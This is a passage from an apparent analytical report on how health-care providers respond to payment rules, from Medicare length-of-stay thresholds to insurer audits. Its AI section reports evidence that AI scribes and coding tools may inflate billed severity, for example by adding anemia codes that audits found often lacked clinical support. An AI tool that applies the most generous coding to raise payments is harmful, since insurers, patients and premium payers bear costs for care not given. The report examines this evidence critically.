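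Hospitals have made similar mistakes. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Nationwide Generally Did Not Comply With Medicare Requirements* covers outpatient heart catheterizations billed together with heart biopsies, and CMS later warned hospitals about their use of modifier 59 on these claims. AAPC's *Let These Surefire Tips Strengthen Your Modifier 25 Coding* reports an older finding of a 35% error rate for modifier 25, or $538 million. The edits are also imperfect. HHS OIG is now examining Medicare payments from 2023 to 2025 for visits billed without a modifier on the day of minor surgery, according to its *Evaluation and Management Services on Same Day as Minor Surgery*.

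These audits are good evidence of overpayment but weaker evidence of adaptation. Medicare had changed its prices, so Dafny could show that hospitals responded to money. An audit measures how many modifiers the records supported at one price, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have used fewer if the second code had paid less.

A false modifier brings the provider money without changing the treatment, and some of that money comes from the patient. Medicare patients normally owe 20% of the allowed amount, and their share for visits billed with eye injections came to about $31 million.

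### Splitting care between bills and between hospitals

Medicare also restricts splitting across dates. Under its payment window, the DRG payment for a hospital stay covers diagnostic tests that the hospital, or a clinic it wholly owns, performed on the day of admission or in the three calendar days before. It also covers outpatient treatment in those three days, unless the hospital attests that the treatment was unrelated to the admission. If a patient is admitted on Friday for planned surgery, the hospital can bill separately for a scan done on Monday but not for one done on Tuesday.

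Moving the scan to Monday costs the hospital nothing and barely affects the patient. The rule alone doesn't show how many hospitals do this. A cluster of tests on the fourth day before admission would suggest that some do, although that is also a sensible time to check that a patient is fit for surgery.

Much more money is at stake when two hospitals treat one patient for the same illness. Long-term-care hospitals take patients who need hospital care for weeks, and must keep their Medicare patients for more than 25 days on average to qualify. An ordinary hospital receives a fixed DRG payment, so it saves money by transferring a patient who will need a long stay, and the long-term-care hospital then collects its own payment. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard 2014 payments for a lung patient who needs prolonged mechanical ventilation as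 $30,480 at an ordinary hospital and $80,098 at a long-term-care hospital.

Medicare has several rules against dividing an illness into too many stays. If a patient leaves a long-term-care hospital for an ordinary one and returns within nine days, Medicare counts the two parts as a single stay, according to MedPAC's *Long-term care hospitals payment system* (2024). The limit is 27 days for a rehabilitation hospital and 45 days for a nursing facility. About half of long-term-care hospitals are inside or next to an ordinary hospital, which makes it easy to send patients back and forth. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) describes another rule for these hospitals. If more than 5% of the patients they send to an ordinary hospital come back, Medicare pays for a single stay.

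Officials also worried that long-term-care hospitals would admit patients for a few days and collect the full payment, so they set a minimum stay for each DRG at five-sixths of its average length (the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long stays). Medicare paid roughly the daily cost of care until a patient reached the minimum, then the full lump sum. The threshold fell on day 23 on average, and reaching it raised the payment by $13,625, or about ten days' worth at the earlier daily rate. The rule was meant to prevent one kind of splitting, but it gave hospitals a reason to time discharges. Dutch officials similarly set a higher tariff for rehabilitation-center stays longer than 14 days to discourage short stays (Gaspar, Croes and colleagues, 2023, *Length of hospital stays and financial incentives*).

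### How bunching reveals a response

Suppose a patient is well enough to leave a long-term-care hospital five days before the threshold. In Einav and colleagues' data, Medicare paid about $1,380 for each day before the threshold, and the average day cost the hospital $1,426. If the hospital keeps her until the threshold, it receives four more daily payments ($5,520) and the jump in payment at the threshold ($13,625), for a total of $19,145. The five days cost it $7,130, so it gains $12,015. A sixth day would cost another $1,426 and bring in no more money. A patient who is nearly well probably costs less than average, which makes waiting more profitable.

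If hospitals act on this arithmetic, discharges will show bunching, an excess of cases just past a cut-off. Economists measure it by comparing expected and actual numbers, as in the German birth-weight study. In this made-up example, the threshold is day 20:

| Day of discharge | Expected without the jump | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 | 30 each day | 20 each day | −10 each day |
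| 20 | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| 21 and later | 30 each day | 30 each day | 0 |

The 50 extra patients discharged on day 20 match the 50 missing from the five days before, so hospitals must have held them back. Ten waited five days, ten waited four, and so on down to one day, which adds up to 150 unnecessary days in the hospital. If the 50 patients had been missing from the days after day 20 instead, hospitals would have been discharging people too early.

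Hospital staff in Germany could produce bunching in birth weights just by recording a different number. To reach a length-of-stay threshold without falsifying records, a hospital has to keep the patient longer, so this kind of adaptation changes the care as well as the bill.

### The "magic day"

People in the industry called the threshold the "magic day." Eliason and colleagues studied Medicare claims from fiscal years 2004 to 2013 and found that long-term-care hospitals discharged 25.7% of their patients in the three days after the threshold, compared with 6.8% in the three days before. In Einav and colleagues' data for 2007 to 2012, the share of stays ending on a given day rose from about 2% to 9% at the threshold.

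Several findings suggest that patients' recovery times don't explain the peak in discharges at the threshold, even though Medicare based the threshold on the average stay. Before October 2002, when Medicare still paid these hospitals by the day, discharges didn't bunch on the days that later became thresholds. Under the new system, the peak moved whenever the threshold did, across DRGs and from year to year. Patients were also more likely to leave on the threshold day if their DRG had a larger jump in payment. Deaths, which a hospital can't schedule, showed no connection to the payment.

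Eliason and colleagues cite Wall Street Journal reporting that staff discussed treatment plans with printouts showing each patient's threshold date, and that bonuses depended partly on discharging patients near it. Discharges clustered near the threshold more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits, and more at hospitals that shared a site with an ordinary hospital than at those that did not. Clustering also increased after either of the two largest chains bought a hospital, which is hard to explain by differences in patients alone. Black patients were particularly likely to have their discharge timed this way.

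Whether the timing harmed anyone is less clear. Patients who left at the threshold were healthier than those who left earlier, and more of them went home or to a less intensive facility, which is consistent with hospitals having kept people who were ready to leave. About 30% of patients in these hospitals die within 90 days of admission, so serious harm could plausibly have raised the death rate, but Einav and colleagues found no convincing sign that it did. Death rates don't capture infections that patients survive or the distress of an unneeded stay, however, and Eliason and colleagues estimate that the financial incentive kept the average patient in the hospital about a week longer.

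That estimate requires a model because the real data are less tidy than the example. Discharges didn't drop sharply just before the threshold, which suggests that hospitals began holding patients back well before it. Both teams therefore modeled a hospital that decides each day whether to keep a patient, weighing the money against the patient's health. In Eliason and colleagues' model, removing the threshold's incentives would have saved Medicare more than $500 million a year on the nine most common DRGs. MedPAC's milder 2014 proposal to replace the jump with higher daily payments would have saved only about $46 million, partly because higher daily payments also encourage hospitals to keep patients longer.

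Medicare removed the jump in payment in fiscal year 2018. It now pays for short stays at a daily rate that rises gradually, as AHA's *CMS issues LTCH PPS final rule FY 2018* (2017) explains. Hospitals can still gain from delaying discharge when the daily payment exceeds the cost of one more day, so *FY 2018 LTCH PPS Medicare fee-for-service final rule released*, from South Dakota's hospital association (SDAHO), overstates the change when it describes it as "removing any financial incentive to delay discharge."

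Average stays didn't get shorter right away. They were 26.6 days in 2018, according to MedPAC's *Long-term care hospital services* (2020), compared with 25.3 days in Einav and colleagues' data. But the average is a poor test of whether the bunching stopped, because hospitals still had to keep it above 25 days to qualify for the higher rates. The remaining patients were also probably sicker, since Medicare began in fiscal year 2016 to cut payments for patients who hadn't needed intensive care or prolonged ventilation, and 66 long-term-care hospitals had closed by the end of fiscal year 2019. Checking whether the peak disappeared would require counts of discharges by day before and after the change.

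### Therapy visits and minutes

A provider can also reach a payment threshold by delivering more of a service. Until 2008, Medicare paid home-health agencies much more for a 60-day period of care once the patient had received 10 therapy visits, and agencies disproportionately provided 10 or slightly more. Medicare then replaced the single large increase with smaller ones at several thresholds, including 6, 14 and 20 visits. Fewer patients then received about 10 visits, and more received enough to reach the new thresholds. Patients' needs are unlikely to have changed in the same pattern within a year.

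Nursing homes had a similar incentive. Medicare sorted their patients into payment bands by minutes of therapy per week. The top band began at 720 minutes, and many homes delivered just over that. A patient who needed 650 minutes then had to undergo extra therapy, which Medicare paid for, while one who needed 800 could get less than was useful, because minutes beyond 720 added nothing to the payment.

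Medicare stopped basing nursing home payments on therapy minutes in October 2019, and homes then provided less therapy. *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* did not find that more patients returned to the hospital as a result. Before the change, nursing homes discharged 19.7% of patients directly to a hospital within 40 days. Afterward, they discharged 18.3%, in line with an existing decline. The estimated immediate effect was an increase of 0.31 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.46 to a rise of 2.09. The study could therefore have missed a modest harm, and hospital returns are a crude measure of whether patients regained the ability to walk.

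Medicare dropped visit counts from its home health payment formula in January 2020. The pandemic began to disrupt home visits within about two months, so it is hard to separate the effects of the new formula from those of patients' reluctance to let therapists in.

### A threshold that disappeared and came back

Traditional Medicare covers care in a skilled nursing facility only after the patient has spent at least three days as a hospital inpatient. The government suspended this rule in March 2020 because of the pandemic and restored it in May 2023. Researchers at Brown University used the rule's return to study more than 600,000 hospital stays from 2023 (Brown University, 2026).

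Open Minds' *Reinstatement Of Medicare's Three-Day Rule Increased Hospital Length Of Stay* reports that after the rule returned in 2023, the share of hospital stays lasting at least three days rose by 1.13 percentage points. Among patients who went on to a nursing facility, it rose by 5.57 points. The rule returned everywhere at once, so something else that year could have lengthened stays, but the larger rise among the patients it affects is what one would expect if the rule was responsible. The share of patients going to nursing facilities didn't change. Hospitals seem to have kept some patients longer so that Medicare would cover their nursing facility care.

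The hospital's DRG payment is fixed, so it usually earns nothing from the extra day and bears the cost of the bed. But the patient avoids a large nursing-facility bill, and the hospital gets a safe place to send someone who can't yet manage at home. Providers therefore respond to thresholds to benefit their patients as well as themselves.

The response may still harm patients. *Patient Routing to Skilled Nursing Facilities* found that Medicare patients were more likely to go to a nursing facility rather than home once their hospital stay reached three days. Some of that increase would appear even if the same patients went to nursing facilities but waited until day three to go. But the study also found that, for patients discharged on day three, going to a nursing facility increased the chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days, mainly because of infections.

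## Have AI scribes and AI coding tools raised bills?

AI scribes and coding tools have probably raised bills, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. In two studies, clinicians who adopted AI scribes billed slightly more than colleagues who hadn't, partly because they saw more patients. Blue Cross insurers found that some diagnoses became much more common in hospitals while the treatment for them did not. The insurers haven't shown that the hospitals where these diagnoses increased fastest were the ones using AI, and most of their figures come from claims rather than medical records.

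### From a conversation to a code

An AI scribe drafts a note from the medically relevant parts of a visit, covering the patient's symptoms, diagnoses and medications, and the clinician corrects and signs it. Some scribes also suggest billing codes, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health. A coding tool works from the written record. Wennberg and colleagues describe software that scans notes, laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, then proposes extra diagnoses or a better-paid combination of codes. A human coder may check each suggestion, unless the coding is fully autonomous.

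Suppose a woman's hemoglobin is 11.8 grams per deciliter before she gives birth and 8.9 the next morning. Her doctor tells her that her blood count has dropped and that she should take iron, and the scribe puts this in the note. The coding tool finds the fall in hemoglobin and the iron order but no diagnosis, so it drafts a query, and the doctor answers "acute blood loss anemia." The hospital adds the code for that diagnosis, D62, to the claim, which moves the stay from DRG 807 to DRG 806 and adds $539 at Medicare's prices.

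A documentation specialist could have sent the same query in 2012. But specialists have time to review only some charts, and they would rarely have prioritized an uncomplicated delivery with $539 at stake. Software can search every chart, so even small gains become worth pursuing.

AI scribes can also raise bills for office visits by making notes more complete. If a doctor sees a patient for a sore knee and also continues her tablets for blood pressure and diabetes, that can be enough for a level 4 visit. A doctor typing the note at the end of a long day might mention only the knee and bill the lower level 3. A scribe records the whole conversation, so the note includes the other two conditions and the doctor can bill level 4.

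Hospitals took up AI scribes and AI coding tools quickly. Wennberg and colleagues cite a fall 2024 survey in which 60% of 43 nonprofit respondents were testing or fully using AI scribes, and 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding. Vendors advertise that the tools increase revenue. One promised hospitals an extra $13,000 a year per clinician from its scribe, and another promised a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding tool, starting on the first day.

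### Anemia after childbirth

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), the federation of Blue Cross insurers, published Wennberg and colleagues' analysis in March 2026. It examines commercially insured hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025, covered by plans with about 62 million members. The researchers called a stay complex if its diagnosis-related group (DRG) included a complication or a major complication. At the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew most, that share rose from 46.8% in the first quarter of the study to 59.8% in the last. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

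Ranking hospitals by growth guarantees a gap between the groups, even if some of the growth is luck. The study's calendar exaggerates the growth as well. Complex stays are more common in fall and winter, and the study begins in spring and ends in winter. Averaging the quarterly figures over full years removes the seasonal effect:

| Twelve months ending | Fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | Other hospitals |
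|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| March 2024 | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| March 2025 | 57.4% | 53.6% |

The fast-growing hospitals still stand out, but their growth didn't speed up. Their share of complex stays rose by 4.6 percentage points in the second year and 4.1 in the third. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, and 2024 and 2025 as the period when early adopters used the tools more heavily. If AI had caused most of the growth, the growth should have accelerated between those periods. Hospitals adopted the tools at different times, so an effect might not show in the averages. But something other than AI, perhaps ordinary documentation programs, was probably already raising coded severity at these hospitals.

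Maternity stays showed one of the clearest increases. For these stays, the researchers divided hospitals into those where the share coded D62 had grown by more than 30% and all others.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals: coded anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: coded anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
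| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates flat, although the rate at the fast-growth hospitals rose by half. The absolute numbers still support their main point, because these hospitals added 83 anemia diagnoses per 1,000 maternity stays but only four transfusions.

Part of the increase may be a correction of earlier undercoding. In 2022, the fast-growth hospitals coded anemia half as often as the others. They also had one transfusion for every five anemia diagnoses, compared with about one for every seven elsewhere, which suggests that they were coding mainly severe cases. If the other hospitals' 2025 rate of 8.2% is about right, which is uncertain, catching up would explain 4.2 points of the 8.3-point increase, but not why the fast-growth hospitals then went well past the others.

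Chance explains some of the starting gap too. The researchers included hospitals with as few as about 250 maternity stays. If that minimum applies to the whole three years, the smallest hospitals had about 21 stays a quarter, and one extra diagnosis would raise their rate by almost five percentage points. A hospital whose starting rate was low by chance was more likely to end up in the fast-growth group. Large hospitals count for more in a combined rate, though, so chance is unlikely to have tripled it.

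Transfusion is also a strict test of whether anemia was real, since doctors generally treat milder cases with iron. Wennberg and colleagues counted transfusions because claims identify them reliably. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a trade-press critique, says the researchers misunderstand how DRGs pay and the coding guidelines, which don't require a hospital to treat a secondary diagnosis in order to code it. It also disputes that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital bill more, and indeed a second complication of the same severity adds nothing to the payment.

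RACmonitor makes a reasonable point about the rules, but insurers could still have overpaid. A hospital that adds women who needed only iron tablets can follow every rule and still collect more than their care costs.

One Blue Cross plan audited charts from a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country, where the share of maternity stays with D62 rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The plan's own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity stays (20% of 23.5%) had a D62 code that met those criteria, and at least 18.8% had one that the plan would reject, which is most of the increase. The valid cases could still exceed the 2.9% coded in 2022, so a little of the growth may have corrected earlier undercoding.

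The audit is the BCBSA research's best evidence of wrong codes because it checked the codes against medical records. But the plan saves money when it finds a code invalid, and the published account doesn't give the number of charts reviewed or the criteria used. Acute anemia has no agreed threshold, and a stricter threshold would invalidate more codes. The audited hospital was also an extreme outlier, so its results are a poor guide to ordinary hospitals.

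None of this establishes that AI was the cause. Wennberg and colleagues have no data on which hospitals in their sample used AI. They rely on timing, adoption surveys, and press releases in which health systems such as UPMC, Emory Healthcare and HCA Healthcare announced AI scribes. Comparing coding growth at those systems with growth elsewhere would have been a rough test, but they don't report one. Even the audited system could have raised its anemia coding with a new query form and no AI.

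The cost estimates are less solid than the anemia figures. Inpatient spending per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that, or 1.8 points, to coding. They compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in 2022–2023. This removes the effect of higher prices, but it counts every additional complex stay as coding, even if the patient really was sicker. Crespin and colleagues' five-state study first estimated how much of the growth came from changes in the patients, but the BCBSA brief doesn't describe a similar step.

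The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* links an estimated $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide to more aggressive coding with AI. Outpatient care makes up more than 70% of that total, but the brief analyzes only inpatient claims. The anemia diagnoses, the best-documented part of the research, added only an estimated $22 million.

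### The $942 million estimate

BCBSA published a second analysis in September 2026. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that more complex hospital stays cost Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, or 69%. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost is less than $5 per person per year. The $942 million can't be added to the $663 million from March, because the periods overlap and the March figure is for the whole country.

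This time BCBSA looked at patients who had major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, diagnoses of partial bowel blockage among them rose by 55%, and diagnoses of acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, rose by 33%. Niasse gives no starting rates, so the percentages are hard to interpret. For example, if 2% of patients had a recorded blockage at first, a 55% increase would bring the share to 3.1%, or about one more patient in 90.

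BCBSA argues that AI can easily find many secondary diagnoses because they can come from a single laboratory value, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Acidosis fits this description well, since a blood test may show it briefly after a long operation, and software can catch a result that a busy surgeon would have ignored. Partial blockage fits less well because doctors usually diagnose it from symptoms and a scan. Its faster growth suggests that single laboratory values aren't the whole explanation.

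As in the March study, anemia diagnoses rose but transfusions did not. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, asked reporters why two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. She acknowledged that some of the new coding might be correct but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026).

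But similar hospitals diverged in their coding long before AI, as Sacarny found with heart failure codes. A hospital today could start billing more than its neighbor by hiring a better documentation team. Hashmi's question is a good reason to audit the hospital that diverged, but it doesn't establish the cause.

BCBSA's Luke Chalker was more cautious than many headlines. According to Bot Mutiny, he told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools were "playing a role." The $942 million is therefore an estimate of what more complex coding cost, and the part due to AI is unknown. BCBSA notes that more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as the complex diagnoses increased, but this evidence again rests on timing. BCBSA's release doesn't name any hospitals or vendors, or establish that any particular diagnosis was improper.

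### Clinicians with and without a scribe

Studies of outpatient visits come closer to isolating the effect of AI, because the researchers know which clinicians had a scribe. The University of California, San Francisco studied nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 of its physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted a scribe. The study measured output in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price. Adopters produced 1.81 more RVUs a week than nonadopters, an increase of 5.8%, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates.

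Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%. If these extra visits were typical, they account for about half of the additional units, and a rise of about 3% in the average units per visit accounts for the rest. Medicare assigns 1.30 units to the doctor's work in a level 3 visit with a returning patient, and 1.92 units in a level 4 visit. Moving roughly one visit in 20 from level 3 to level 4 could produce this rise, but the physicians may also have performed more procedures or seen patients with more serious problems. The study's lead author, Jay Holmgren, considers it an open question whether the gains reflect more services or different coding.

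Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups, which UCSF interprets as a sign that the AI-drafted notes met their standards. Equal denial rates are weak evidence that the codes were right, because an insurer usually pays for an office visit without reading the note. If it does ask for the note, it compares the code with text that the scribe drafted, which is its only account of the visit.

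A larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, found a smaller effect. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom received access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The study compared the change in weekly visits among adopters with the change among nonadopters (a difference-in-differences design). Adopters' visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week, while nonadopters' fell from 26.3 to 24.5, so the drop was about 0.4 visits smaller for adopters. After statistical adjustments, the difference was 0.49 visits a week.

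To estimate revenue, the researchers multiplied each clinician's visits at every level by Medicare's price for that level. Adoption added $167 per clinician per month, with a margin of error from $87 to $248. The researchers suggest the money may have come from additional visits or a shift toward levels 4 and 5. Each clinician had about two extra visits a month, so the added revenue comes to roughly $79 per extra visit. Medicare pays more than that for a level 4 visit, so the extra visits could account for most or all of the added revenue without any change in coding.

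The two studies aren't independent, because UCSF was one of the five centers and supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters. In both, clinicians mostly chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may already have been planning to see more patients or pay more attention to billing. Comparing each clinician with their own past helps correct for differences that don't change over time, but not for plans like these.

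Rotenstein and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect of regular use. They counted everyone who received access as an adopter, but only about 32% of adopters used the scribe for at least half of their visits. Those regular users saw one more patient a week than nonadopters. The study's best data cover only the first five months after adoption, and clinicians may bill differently once they learn what a fuller note can support.

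At Medicare's prices, the two estimates come to about $3,000 and $2,000 a year per clinician. The vendor's $13,000 is more than four times the higher estimate. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which would narrow the gap, and a vendor is likely to advertise its most successful customers.

### Visit levels at six health systems

Trilliant Health examined six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. It measured the share of office visits billed at level 4 or 5 in 2018 and 2024, using claims from all types of insurer.

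| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 → 2024 | New patients, 2018 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% → 67.2% | 51.3% → 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% → 52.7% | 42.9% → 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% → 72.9% | 60.5% → 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% → 60.2% | 44.5% → 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% → 64.6% | 47.5% → 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% → 57.7% | 43.7% → 60.2% |

High-level visits became more common everywhere, but the study can't show that scribes caused the increase. It has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and Trilliant says adoption accelerated only in the last two years or so. The 2021 rewrite of the rules for office visits also falls in the middle of the study period. Apathy and colleagues found that the combined share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose 2.8 percentage points within four months of that change, well before most doctors had a scribe.

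Trilliant's earlier national figures also support this. In physician offices across the country, level 4 visits by returning patients rose 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023, from 38.5% to 45.0% of the total, not counting level 5. Many offices had no AI scribe in that period. The increases in the table, between 7 and 12 points for returning patients over a period one year longer, aren't dramatically larger. The six systems already ranged from 40.9% to 65.3% in 2018, a wider gap than the change at any of them over the next six years.

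The increase also varied by diagnosis. From 2021 to 2024, after the new rules had taken effect, the share of high-level visits rose from 46.6% to 62.9% among returning patients whose main code described a check-up, screening or similar reason for the visit rather than a disease. For ear diseases, it rose only from 33.1% to 35.0%. Scribes could explain this pattern, since doctors often discuss long-standing conditions at a check-up but stick to one problem when treating an ear infection. It could also be explained by doctors learning to use the new rules.

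Trilliant thinks better documentation is the most likely explanation and fraud is unlikely. It argues that AI follows coding rules more consistently than people do, and that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems. But a shared incentive can push unrelated hospitals in the same direction without a conspiracy. The rules also leave room for judgment, particularly about how complex a decision was, and a tool can apply the most generous defensible reading to every visit. Trilliant usefully suggests that auditors could check its theory by comparing bills with the time-stamped visit records that scribes create.

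### Would accurate codes settle the argument?

Hospitals reject the insurers' account. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated. It again cites older, sicker patients and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care, and adds new coding rules as a reason. It attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker patients. The fact sheet came out in August, before the September analysis, but the association gave CNBC a similar response to that analysis.

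These explanations fit bowel surgery better than childbirth. Nearly all American births still take place in hospitals, so a shift to outpatient care hasn't left hospitals with only the sicker mothers. An aging population also can't explain why anemia coding tripled in three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

The association's stronger argument is that insurers have been inconsistent. It cites filings and statements in which large insurers described their own members as sicker and in need of more care. If the insurers are right, some of the extra severity on hospital claims is real. The March study covered people with commercial insurance, so this would weaken BCBSA's estimates only if it applies to them and not just to members of Medicare and Medicaid plans. The association also objects to insurers automatically cutting payments in response to alleged upcoding.

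The hospital association says that clinicians and hospitals are legally required to code correctly and that people check the AI's output, but it doesn't report how often they reject a suggestion. A high rejection rate would show that people are checking, while a low one could mean either that the tools are accurate or that staff approve suggestions without checking them. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells AI tools for health care administration, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding and worries that people trust the output too much. A wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record long after the insurer has paid the bill.

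Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system rather than AI, LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). A provider-side expert quoted by HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance professionals, likewise attributed the increase in BCBSA's March study to more accurate documentation. Vendors that advertise higher revenue can hardly deny that their tools raise bills, so they have to defend the additional codes as correct.

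The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that participants in its January 2026 workshop expected AI to raise spending even if the coding was accurate. This was largely a judgment rather than a new measurement. The participants came from hospitals, technology firms and federal agencies as well as insurers, but the workshop's confidentiality rule makes it impossible to tell who held this view. Some also worried that AI-written arguments for medical necessity would lead to more approvals, which would increase the amount of care as well as its price.

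Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment. In his view, AI makes it easier to act on existing incentives.

Nearly 70% of the health plans that the consulting firm PwC surveyed ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three forces raising commercial costs in 2027, according to Olsen's *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (2026). The survey measures the opinions of actuaries at 27 plans (AJMC, 2026), and the plans have an interest in blaming providers. But actuaries' forecasts help set premiums, so they can cost patients money even if they are wrong. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first,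 though he thinks later savings will justify it, according to Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

How long the extra cost lasts depends on the contract. Medicare's slow correction of DRG weights does little to reduce it for childbirth, even where a private contract uses those weights. If hospitals add D62 to thousands of deliveries by privately insured women, almost none of those claims enter Medicare's calculation, so the weight for DRG 806 stays about the same. The insurer keeps paying the higher price until it renegotiates the rate or begins to challenge the codes.

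## How do insurers respond to heavier coding, and how do providers respond in turn?

Insurers audit claims after paying them, deny claims before paying them, and increasingly pay for a cheaper code than the one the doctor billed, which is called downcoding. Providers respond by buying software, resubmitting claims, turning away some patients and lobbying for laws against the insurers' methods. Medicare's hospital audits saved it far more than they cost. Denials and automatic downcoding leave doctors with much of the cost of checking claims, which is hardest on small practices. AI makes individual steps cheaper for the side that uses it, but there is no evidence yet that the whole process costs less.

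### Medicare's audits of short hospital stays

Medicare's fixed DRG payment makes short hospital stays unusually profitable. In 2011 Medicare let its recovery auditors start reclaiming payments for stays that patients hadn't needed. The money the auditors reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. Their algorithms flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or coder then read the records. In 2011, these reviewers found an overpayment in 37% of cases, an underpayment in 6% and no error in the rest.

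Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, measured how hospitals responded to audits. Auditors targeted hospitals with doubtful claims, so heavily audited hospitals already differed from the rest. Shi therefore compared similar hospitals on either side of the borders between the four auditing firms' regions, where audit rates could differ widely because some firms were much more aggressive than others. Where the auditor checked one more stay in every hundred in 2011, hospitals made 1.9% fewer Medicare admissions by 2012. Most of the drop was in stays of two days or less, which fell by 4.6%.

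By 2015, that extra auditing had cost Medicare about $88,000 in fees per hospital. In return, Medicare recovered $232,000 and saved roughly $1.85 million on admissions that didn't happen, or about $24 for every dollar spent. The return would have been $29 without a 2014 settlement that gave hospitals back part of the money. When officials judged the program, they counted only the recovered payments and so missed nearly 90% of the savings.

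The $24 is the return to Medicare alone and leaves out what hospitals spent on compliance, which was $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of that spending came in 2011. Some of it probably went on software that compares a patient's record with the payer's coverage rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit. In 2010, 59% of hospitals already had such software, and the extra auditing made a hospital 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade it in 2012. Hospitals complained, and Medicare paused the program. Admissions stayed low even so, perhaps because hospitals still had the software and knew that auditors could review these stays later.

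Hospitals could have saved Medicare money by turning away patients who needed to be admitted. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected a stay from these audits if it spanned two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11:30 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 24.5 hours, but one who arrives an hour later has to stay 47.5 hours, so the hospital runs a greater risk of an audit if it admits the later patient.

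After the rule took effect, Florida hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who came after midnight, compared with those who came before midnight, and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation. Observation means keeping a patient in the hospital but billing for outpatient care. These after-midnight patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the middle range of severity, where admissions fell by as much as a quarter.

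The share of patients sent straight home didn't change, so the patients who lost an admission still got hospital care, classified as observation. The finding on return visits therefore suggests that observation is a fair substitute for a short admission, but it doesn't show that these patients could safely have gone home. Medicare pays for observation too, so the drop in inpatient payments overstates what it saved on them. Observation also doesn't count toward the three-day inpatient stay that Medicare requires before it covers nursing facility care, so some patients may have ended up with bills that wouldn't show up in a study of return visits.

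Hospitals don't seem to have falsified arrival times, since Shi found no cluster of arrivals just before midnight like the clusters in German birth weights. The audits also reduced the number of diagnoses hospitals recorded per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. Auditors looking for unnecessary stays may therefore also have reduced upcoding.

### What it costs a doctor to get paid

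After an audit, an insurer has to recover money it has already paid, whereas after a denial it still has the money and the doctor must decide whether to pursue it. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues tracked these disputes across more than 80 million visits between 2013 and 2015 in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, using the electronic notices that insurers send with each payment or refusal.

The notices don't record what a practice spends on resubmitting a claim, so the researchers inferred it from doctors' choices about whether to resubmit. If a practice gives up on denied items worth $20 but pursues those worth $60, and has a 50% chance of success with either, then trying again must cost it between $10 and $30. The full model also allows for repeated denials and for differences between states, reasons for denial and practice sizes.

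| | Medicaid | Medicare | Private insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with at least one item denied at first | 24.2% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Average cost of one resubmission | $14 | $10 | $17 |
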